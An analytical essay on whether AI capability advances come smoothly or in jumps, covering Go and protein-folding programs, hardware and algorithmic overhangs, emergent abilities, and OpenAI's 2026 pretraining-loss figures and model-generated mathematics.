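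The Go programs kept improving quickly. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rates four versions on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four.

| Version | Date of match or publication | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
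| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 |

Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 in the 2016 paper. AlphaGo's initial lead was therefore about 1,200 points, and its developers added another 1,700 over the next fifteen months. Ratings based largely on games between related programs may overstate how much stronger each version would be against other opponents.

Earlier Go programs chose moves by tree search, playing out many possible continuations partly at random and counting the wins. AlphaGo kept this search but added neural networks that suggested promising moves and judged positions. AlphaGo Zero dropped the random playouts and the records of human games, and learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. Tree search remained central to the program, but the hand-made knowledge around it became unnecessary.

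### AlphaFold 2, 2020

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complex shapes, and working out a shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, research groups have competed every two years in a contest called CASP to predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the shape found by experiment, and consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results.

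On the hardest targets in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, the best group's median score showed no clear rise between 2006 and 2016, when it was about 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 across all targets. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

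If scores had kept improving at the 2016–2018 rate, they would have reached about 78 in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 was roughly a year ahead of that trend. The flat decade before 2016 is not a useful baseline. Any trend is approximate because the targets differ from one contest to the next.

The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 replaced both steps with one network, which DeepMind trained to produce the shape directly. It learned from about 170,000 known structures that biologists had placed in a public archive over several decades, and from large databases of protein sequences. The jump therefore drew on an overhang of data that was available to many groups but that none had used so well. Academic groups soon adopted similar networks, and most of the leading entrants in the 2022 contest used AlphaFold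 2 in some form.

### Does competition make progress smooth?

Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gives the best-known argument that progress should usually be smooth. When many people are trying to improve something, they take the easy gains as soon as they appear, so a large, easy gain remains only if everyone has missed it. Before anyone builds a system that does the job extremely well, somebody will probably have built one that does it slightly worse.

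Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, describes a related mechanism. If projects become a little cheaper every year, one that is a wonderful bargain this year was already a good one last year, so someone should have done it then. She points out that nuclear weapons do not really fit this account, even though they were no bargain at first. A few years earlier, most physicists had not thought the weapons were possible, so they had not been rejecting the project as too expensive.

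The AI Impacts survey offers some support for Christiano. The six trends that came closest to measuring a product's main purpose averaged only 0.3 jumps each, none of them large, while trends in product features averaged 4.6. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* reports only one jump, equal to ten years of progress, from 1841 to 1909, when shipping companies competed for the fastest crossing. After 1919, when crossing time mattered less as a goal, aircraft produced four jumps of 19 to 25 years each. AI Impacts calls this weak support because the technology changed as well as the level of competition.

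Yudkowsky's answer, developed in a public exchange with Christiano in late 2021, is that the measures people compete on are often not the ones that turn out to matter. With nuclear weapons, for example, energy per dollar may have stayed much the same, but one aircraft could destroy a city, which had previously taken a fleet. Grace allows that the cost of delivering weapons may have changed more abruptly than the cost of explosives. Another objection is that an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find some measure that changed smoothly. The claim that progress is smooth is useful only if someone names the measure beforehand.

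Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recommends studying underlying mechanisms instead of historical analogies. He describes Enrico Fermi's test of the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. Each time Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled. After one more pull, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Fermi predicted this change because he understood the reaction, whereas an observer with only the earlier readings would have expected the level to settle again. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that people often confuse this event with the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons. The reactor test shows that a trend can break at a point that theory identifies. Whether AI has such a point depends on how AI systems improve, including how much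 they can speed up research on their own successors.

The four computing cases are awkward for both sides, because each jump happened on a measure that people were already competing on.

| Case | Earlier competitors | What the winner added | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | Governments and large manufacturers | A very large machine for climate research | 1.5 to almost 4 |
| AlexNet | Research teams, for two years | A neglected method, GPUs and more data | 3 to 6 |
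| AlphaGo | Mostly small teams, for decades | Neural networks and a large company's resources | Over 4, perhaps 8 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Academic groups, since 1994 | A new kind of network and a large company's resources | About 1 by the recent trend |

Christiano's side can reply that the number of competitors matters less than how much they spend. Go programs and protein prediction had attracted skilled people for decades but little money, and the jumps came when a rich laboratory joined. This is plausible, and it suggests that jumps should be smaller on benchmarks that several companies are now spending billions of dollars to improve. But the reply weakens the argument unless someone says in advance how much effort is enough, because any jump could otherwise be attributed to a previous lack of effort. The Earth Simulator is the hardest case to explain this way, because governments were already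 spending heavily on supercomputers.

Yudkowsky's point about the wrong measures explains nuclear weapons better than these four cases. Research groups competed on CASP scores, which measured something close to what biologists wanted, and the scores still jumped. The cases support his advice about mechanisms more strongly. Past Go ratings suggested another decade of gradual improvement and contained no information about what neural networks would add. People who followed progress in image recognition after 2012 had better grounds for expecting a surprise.

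The sizes of the jumps fit Christiano's view better. None of the four clearly exceeded ten years of earlier progress, while the largest in the AI Impacts survey equaled centuries of it. His argument seems to support a limit on how far ahead a newcomer can get on a measure that others are competing to improve, but not the expectation that every step will be small.

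## Unused hardware and better algorithms

Hardware accumulates because people want it for some other purpose. Someone then finds a method that can exploit it, and developers redirect money towards that method. AlexNet, for example, ran on chips designed for video games, and the pattern later recurred with language models on a much larger scale. The effects of more hardware and better algorithms multiply, so performance rises faster than it would from either alone.

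### Game chips and the text of the web

A graphics chip (GPU) draws a picture by calculating many pixels at once. Training a neural network also takes huge numbers of simple calculations that can run at the same time, so years of spending by gamers paid for much of what AI researchers needed. People had also filled the web with text for their own reasons. The chips and the text were both in use, but almost nobody was using them to train large language models.

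Before 2017, the standard design for language programs was the LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a memory forward. This leaves much of a parallel chip unused. In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, which processes all the words of a training passage at once.

The Transformer also needs fewer operations than the LSTM for the same result, and this advantage grows as developers use more hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and Transformers and compared the compute they needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern Transformer for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. The researchers extrapolated from these results and estimated that the gain was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352-fold at the scale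 of 2023 runs, the latter even for an early Transformer without later refinements.

According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, using 32 of Google's AI chips for a week at a cost of about $43,000. A large company could have spent thousands of times as much. By the definition in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, this gap in spending was an enormous overhang.

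Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in the compute of notable models, and estimate that algorithms became 2.1 times more efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the two gives annual growth of about 8.6-fold in effective compute, which is the compute the old algorithm would have needed for the same result.

The GPUs in people's homes contributed little to this directly, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The games industry supplied a mature design and the factories to make it, but AI developers still had to buy most of the machines. The training text was closer to a pure overhang, since anyone could copy it immediately. Even so, developers took years to use up these stocks, so much of the gain appeared as fast growth rather than a single jump.

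### New software on old machines

One way to measure unused potential in hardware is to run old and new software on the same machine. The best-known result concerns linear programming, a method of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when all the costs and limits are straight-line relationships. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's council of science advisers, gives an example from the optimization expert Martin Grötschel, which brianpeiris quotes in *Algorithms Rule Performance*. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made the solution roughly 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it roughly 43,000 times faster again.

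Slides from Gurobi (2015), a company that makes such software, show the test behind the larger factor. On the same Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of a program called CPLEX took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 82-year figure is an estimate of how long the 1988 version would have taken on a machine 1,000 times slower.

A single problem can be far from typical. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared average solving times and found that algorithms had improved about ninefold for linear programming and about 50-fold for harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. The algorithmic gains were about 12% and 23% a year, whereas Grötschel's example implies a doubling every year. Koch and colleagues add that their averages vary widely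 and considerably understate algorithmic progress.

*Measuring hardware overhang* reports a test of Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, at the computing power of 1990s machines. Stockfish reached world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 with the power of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, to beat him in 1997. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish would have rated about 3,000 on an ordinary desktop from that year. At its largest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

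The test simulated the old machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search, but left it a modern amount of memory, so it probably overstates how well Stockfish would have played on them. On even slower machines the gap shrinks, because no program can do much with very little computing power. The type of algorithm matters too. A chess program that uses a neural network needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor, and some old machines could not have run it.

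A reader of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* raised a more basic objection to all such comparisons. Researchers find good algorithms largely by trial and error, and without cheap computing they would never have run most of the trials. The 1994 desktop could have played at Kasparov's level with the right software, but programmers at the time probably could not have written it. These tests therefore measure how much of the hardware's potential was unused, but give little evidence about whether anyone could have used it at the time.

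### How fast language models become cheaper to train

Researchers usually measure software progress in language models by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes nine units of compute today will take one unit in two years.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers only pretraining. Ho and colleagues derived a rate from the ability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for all training, including post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls.

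| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with record ability | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 200 around its forecast of 20 |

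The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate at two to six times a year. The higher catch-up figures partly reflect the advantages of following other developers. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a better one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation spreads existing abilities quickly but does not by itself create new ones, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to jumps at the frontier.

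Catch-up estimates also depend on very few models. MIRI's figures for different levels of ability range from 2× to about 30,000× per year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of 57×. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed the high estimates to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which had used an unusual amount of compute. Removing both models lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median unchanged. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

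With more data, the result still depends on how much ability extra compute buys. Ho and colleagues assume:

C = k log F + b

A model's ability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms and data, b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k), where k measures how much ability improves with extra compute. The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which give a factor of about 6. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The highest, 0.20, led to a yearly factor of about 4, and the lowest, 0.12, led to about 20. The factor is larger when k is low because compute then explains less of the progress, so more of it is attributed to algorithms.

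Gundlach and colleagues doubt that a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress applies to training runs of every size. They accounted for a 3,360-fold gain from better algorithms by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Both help more in larger runs. In runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by current standards, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. Most of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from these two advances helping more as training runs grow. The main weakness is that the experiments used very small models, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the results across about five orders of magnitude.

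Better training data also lowers costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less than the original cost. It roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning the software to the hardware and 8 to better text. If this is about right, it is misleading to call much of the saving "algorithmic progress".

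The dependence on scale matters for jumps because a method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable in small tests. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. This scale dependence partly answers Christiano's argument that competitors take easy gains as soon as they appear, since they may leave a large gain unused for years if nobody can see it without an expensive experiment.

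### How many copies one cluster can run

When a training run ends, the machines that trained the model can run it instead. A rough calculation shows how many copies they could support. All of these inputs are assumptions and do not describe a particular model:

- The training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days.
- The model has 10¹² active parameters, the numbers it uses to process each token.
- Each token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition.
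- Each copy produces 100 tokens a second.
- The machines do as much useful arithmetic per second when running the model as when training it.

The calculation is then:

- Speed of the cluster: 5 × 10²⁶ / 8.64 million seconds = about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second
- Cost of a token: 2 × 10¹² FLOP
- Output: about 29 million tokens a second
- Copies: 29 million / 100 = about 290,000

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, expects millions of copies. Slowing each copy to 10 tokens a second would be enough to reach 2.9 million, though together they would do no more work.

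The size of the model matters less than it seems. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the cost of a token in training at about three times its cost in use. If the whole run consists of pretraining, then:

Copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

The number of parameters cancels out because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. The assumed run would have covered about 83 trillion tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so, as *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* argues, a model trained with more compute can run in more copies on its own training cluster. If data and parameters grow by the same factor, ten times the compute over the same 100 days allows about 3.2 times as many copies. Better algorithms further increase the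 number of copies over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about threefold a year.

Memory can also limit the number of copies. For every token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far, called the context. Many copies can share one reading of the parameters, but each needs its own context. If the cluster has 145,000 chips that can each read 3 terabytes a second, memory would allow 435,000 copies with 10 gigabytes of context each, so arithmetic would remain the tighter limit. With 100 gigabytes each, which a very long context might need, memory would allow only about 44,000 copies, even before counting the time spent reading parameters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the memory bandwidth of all AI chips at 70 million terabytes a second in March 2026, enough for at most 7 million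 copies with 100 gigabytes of context each.

Copies of a model can handle fewer tasks when each one requires long reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the concern that models increasingly depend on extra computing each time someone uses them. If a task takes a hundred times as much reasoning, the same cluster can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The copies would also compete with paying customers and the next training run for machines.

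### Has the stock been spent?

AI developers can no longer rely on cheap chips and text that were produced for other industries. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for only a year or two before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Both also spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, whereas GPT-2 learned from text that was free to copy. A developer that wants a much larger training run now has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity. Idle hardware is therefore unlikely to cause the next jump in capability, unless a pause in training lets chips pile up again.

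The shortage need not stop growth. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study that found that the limits on compute, power and data up to 2030 could probably be overcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the largest training runs would use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if their compute kept growing fivefold a year. But most of the hardware this would require does not exist yet, so it is not an overhang.

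A new algorithm could still release a hardware overhang even when chips are scarce, because developers can find a use for every chip without getting as much as possible out of each one. An algorithm that did ten times as much with the same chips would equal about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess. A gap as large as the one in chess would equal four to six years at the slower rate. The effect could also be quick, since the chips are already installed.

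*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts a new kind of AI that needs very little compute to reach human-level ability. No such method exists, and algorithmic progress in language models has been less dramatic. Gundlach and colleagues found one change of the necessary size between 2012 and 2023, the Transformer, and its full benefit required far more hardware than anyone was using in 2017.

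The same evidence counts against a sudden change on small machines. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a future in which one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A GPU that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, roughly 160,000 times less than the training run assumed above. Better algorithms would close that gap in about five years if their efficiency improved tenfold each year, or about eleven years if it improved threefold. If gains on small runs remain as slow as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, closing the gap would take several decades.

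## Smooth training progress and abrupt abilities

More compute and better algorithms reduce a language model's prediction error regularly enough that developers can forecast the error before a training run starts. Particular abilities improve much less regularly. Larger and larger models may fail almost completely at a task until one does it well, even though the prediction error changes as usual at that point. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps come from the task, the scoring or a real change inside the model, and the answer affects whether anyone could have predicted them.

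### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of its error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model gives "chocolate" some probability. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for the other tokens and averages the results:

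Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

This average is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is 1.54 and the perplexity is 4.6. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the loss falls to 1.30 and the perplexity to 3.7. Developers measure the loss on text held out of the training data, so that the model cannot have memorised it.

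For models built in the same way, the loss falls with training compute along a smooth curve:

L = aC^(−b) + c

C is the compute, and researchers fit a, b and c to the results of small training runs. The constant c is a floor on the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code.

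Arithmetic improved more abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues note that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. As earlier models grew, they got worse at judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed this decline.

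### Tasks with many steps

One explanation for such breaks needs nothing more than multiplication. If a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then:

Chance of success = pⁿ

A model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
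|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically never |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | Practically never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A rise of four percentage points in single-step accuracy can make a model look as if it went from nearly useless to fairly useful when it is tested only on 100-step tasks. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the tasks it can do, which may help explain why time horizons grow exponentially.

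In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how many steps models can carry out without a mistake. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and told them which words to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolated the ability to keep going without error. Larger models kept going for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 steps in one go, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

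In the experiment, models also became more likely to make a mistake once their context contained earlier ones. The simple formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so it underestimated how often long tasks would fail. Reasoning before each answer largely removed this effect. In ordinary work the formula can instead be too pessimistic, because a model that notices and repairs an error does not fail the whole task. A model that learns to check its work could therefore improve abruptly on long tasks even if its accuracy on single steps barely changes.

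### Pass-or-fail scoring

The vocabulary of this dispute comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, but Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, clearly did better.

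Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, and found that performance improved steadily with size.

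Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that small tests can miss abilities that models rarely show. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% has about a 55% chance of getting nothing right in 100 attempts, in which case an evaluator would record its ability as zero. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model put the most probability on the right choice.

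This is strong evidence that many reported jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. The jumps still matter to users, since a multiplication answer with one wrong digit is wrong and a cyberattack that fails at the last step has failed. A smoother score is useful as a warning only if evaluators choose it in advance, and for a complex ability they may not know what partial success looks like.

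Some abilities still appear abruptly when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of several sizes, trained on the same data, at equal loss. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On school mathematics problems and broad knowledge tests, they stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scores on the knowledge tests with a continuous measure. This supports the idea that some abilities have a threshold in loss, although the figure of 2.2 applies only to the data the researchers used.

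### Changes inside the model

Small networks provide the clearest evidence of abrupt learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of the possible problems in division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, and tested it on the rest. The network answered nearly all its training problems correctly in under 1,000 training steps. It showed hardly any ability on the others until about 100,000 steps, and solved them nearly perfectly after almost a million. They named this delayed generalization grokking.

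*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examined the inner workings of a similar network, which learned addition modulo 113 by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. At first the network memorised the training problems. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, it gradually built the rotation method, but its answers to new problems remained poor. Accuracy on new problems rose sharply only later, as the network discarded what it had memorised. For thousands of passes, the network had a small capability overhang, because it contained a working method that no test of its answers would have revealed.

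Grokking depends on repeating a small set of examples many times, which is not how developers usually pretrain large language models. But language models also go through sudden changes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that models form a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns during a short period early in training. Their ability to use earlier parts of a text improves sharply at the same time, and the loss curve has a visible bump. In larger models, changes of this kind could easily be hidden in the average loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that a model learns many separate skills, each fairly abruptly, starting with the ones it needs most often. On this account, the total loss falls smoothly because no single skill contributes much to it.

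Chance also affects the model size at which an ability suddenly appears. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values, and tested whether they could handle longer inputs than those in training. Among copies of the same size, the results clustered into successes and failures. The proportion of successes rose gradually with model size, but a series with one model of each size could still show a sudden jump. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a frontier training run, so part of an apparent threshold may be due to chance in a single run.

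These mechanisms can all operate at once. They also explain why abilities can remain uncertain even when the forecast of loss is accurate. Loss is an average over every token, and a developer cannot determine from the forecast which skills will improve or how many correct steps a task needs.

Researchers can forecast some particular abilities, but not far ahead. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. By varying the amount of extra training, they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This gives about a year's warning at the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and the method works only for tasks that somebody has thought to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the unpredictable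 emergence of new abilities among the main technical obstacles to managing AI risks.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders had little data for comparing the loss of leading models with their abilities. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's pretrained models on a held-out part of the company's own code. He proposes the measure as a basis for comparing developers and agreeing on limits. The table also converts these figures to perplexity and to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token.

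| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | About 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model in OpenAI's mathematics tests | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A run of new mathematical results |
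| Future models | 0.68–0.7 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

Such small differences in average loss could have large effects if the improvement is concentrated in a few tokens. Most tokens in a program are either easy to predict, such as a closing bracket, or largely arbitrary, such as the name of a variable. Suppose the whole fall from 0.80 to 0.76 came from one token in every hundred, at points where writing the program takes real insight. The loss on those tokens would have fallen by 4, enough to raise the probability of the right choice from 1% to about 55%. Nobody has shown that the gains are this concentrated.

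Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses over time, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This faster fall is still consistent with the smooth curve relating loss to compute, since one much larger training run can lower loss sharply in a short time without leaving that curve. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

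In a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the bend. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model known internally as Spud, and applied two years of accumulated research and hardware it had not yet been able to use fully. That would make the acceleration a release of overhangs in hardware and algorithms. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out. Pachocki gives a broadly similar account, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If they are right, the pace should slow once the stored gains run out, unless something else replaces them.

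### The mathematical results

OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki reports that after the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers arrived one after another in a single discussion thread, including solutions to questions that former mathematicians on the staff had thought about for years. Comparing results on these problems is more informative than a new benchmark, because OpenAI had already tried the same kind of problem on weaker models.

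On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Pachocki doesn't name the model that had a loss of 0.76. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that the Navier–Stokes result came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, the loss figure is probably for the model that wrote the manuscripts.

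Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A successful check rules out hidden gaps in the proof, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the collection includes a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. At least the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure. The 722 manuscripts should therefore not all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

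A long proof has many steps and either passes or fails, so a model that makes slightly fewer errors per step could go from almost never finishing one to often finishing one. If this explains the jump, earlier models would have produced many proofs that failed at only one or two points. If their attempts instead lacked the central idea, a new internal skill would be a more likely explanation. OpenAI has more than a year of failed attempts from its older models and could grade them to investigate this.

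Other companies have made similar claims. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. He adds that Google's systems have begun to produce proofs too. A claim this large needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, the ability appeared at several companies within a short time, which could mean that their models reached similar levels of loss or that the companies adopted similar methods after pretraining.

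### Objections to loss as a measure of ability

Loss and ability are correlated across OpenAI's successive models, but nearly everything else about the models was improving too. In his article on the figures, thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results and asks how much of the correlation exists simply because all measures improve over time. The figures show that causes other than loss matter. As thezvi reads OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, released earlier than GPT-5.2, already scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of that progress must have come after pretraining, mainly from reasoning, which Pachocki acknowledges does not lower perplexity.

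A better test would compare models with the same loss from different developers. thezvi reports that Microsoft has made one such comparison possible by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out code, with OpenAI's permission. It got 0.819, close to the result for the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If loss largely determines what later training can draw out, similar post-training should give the two models similar abilities.

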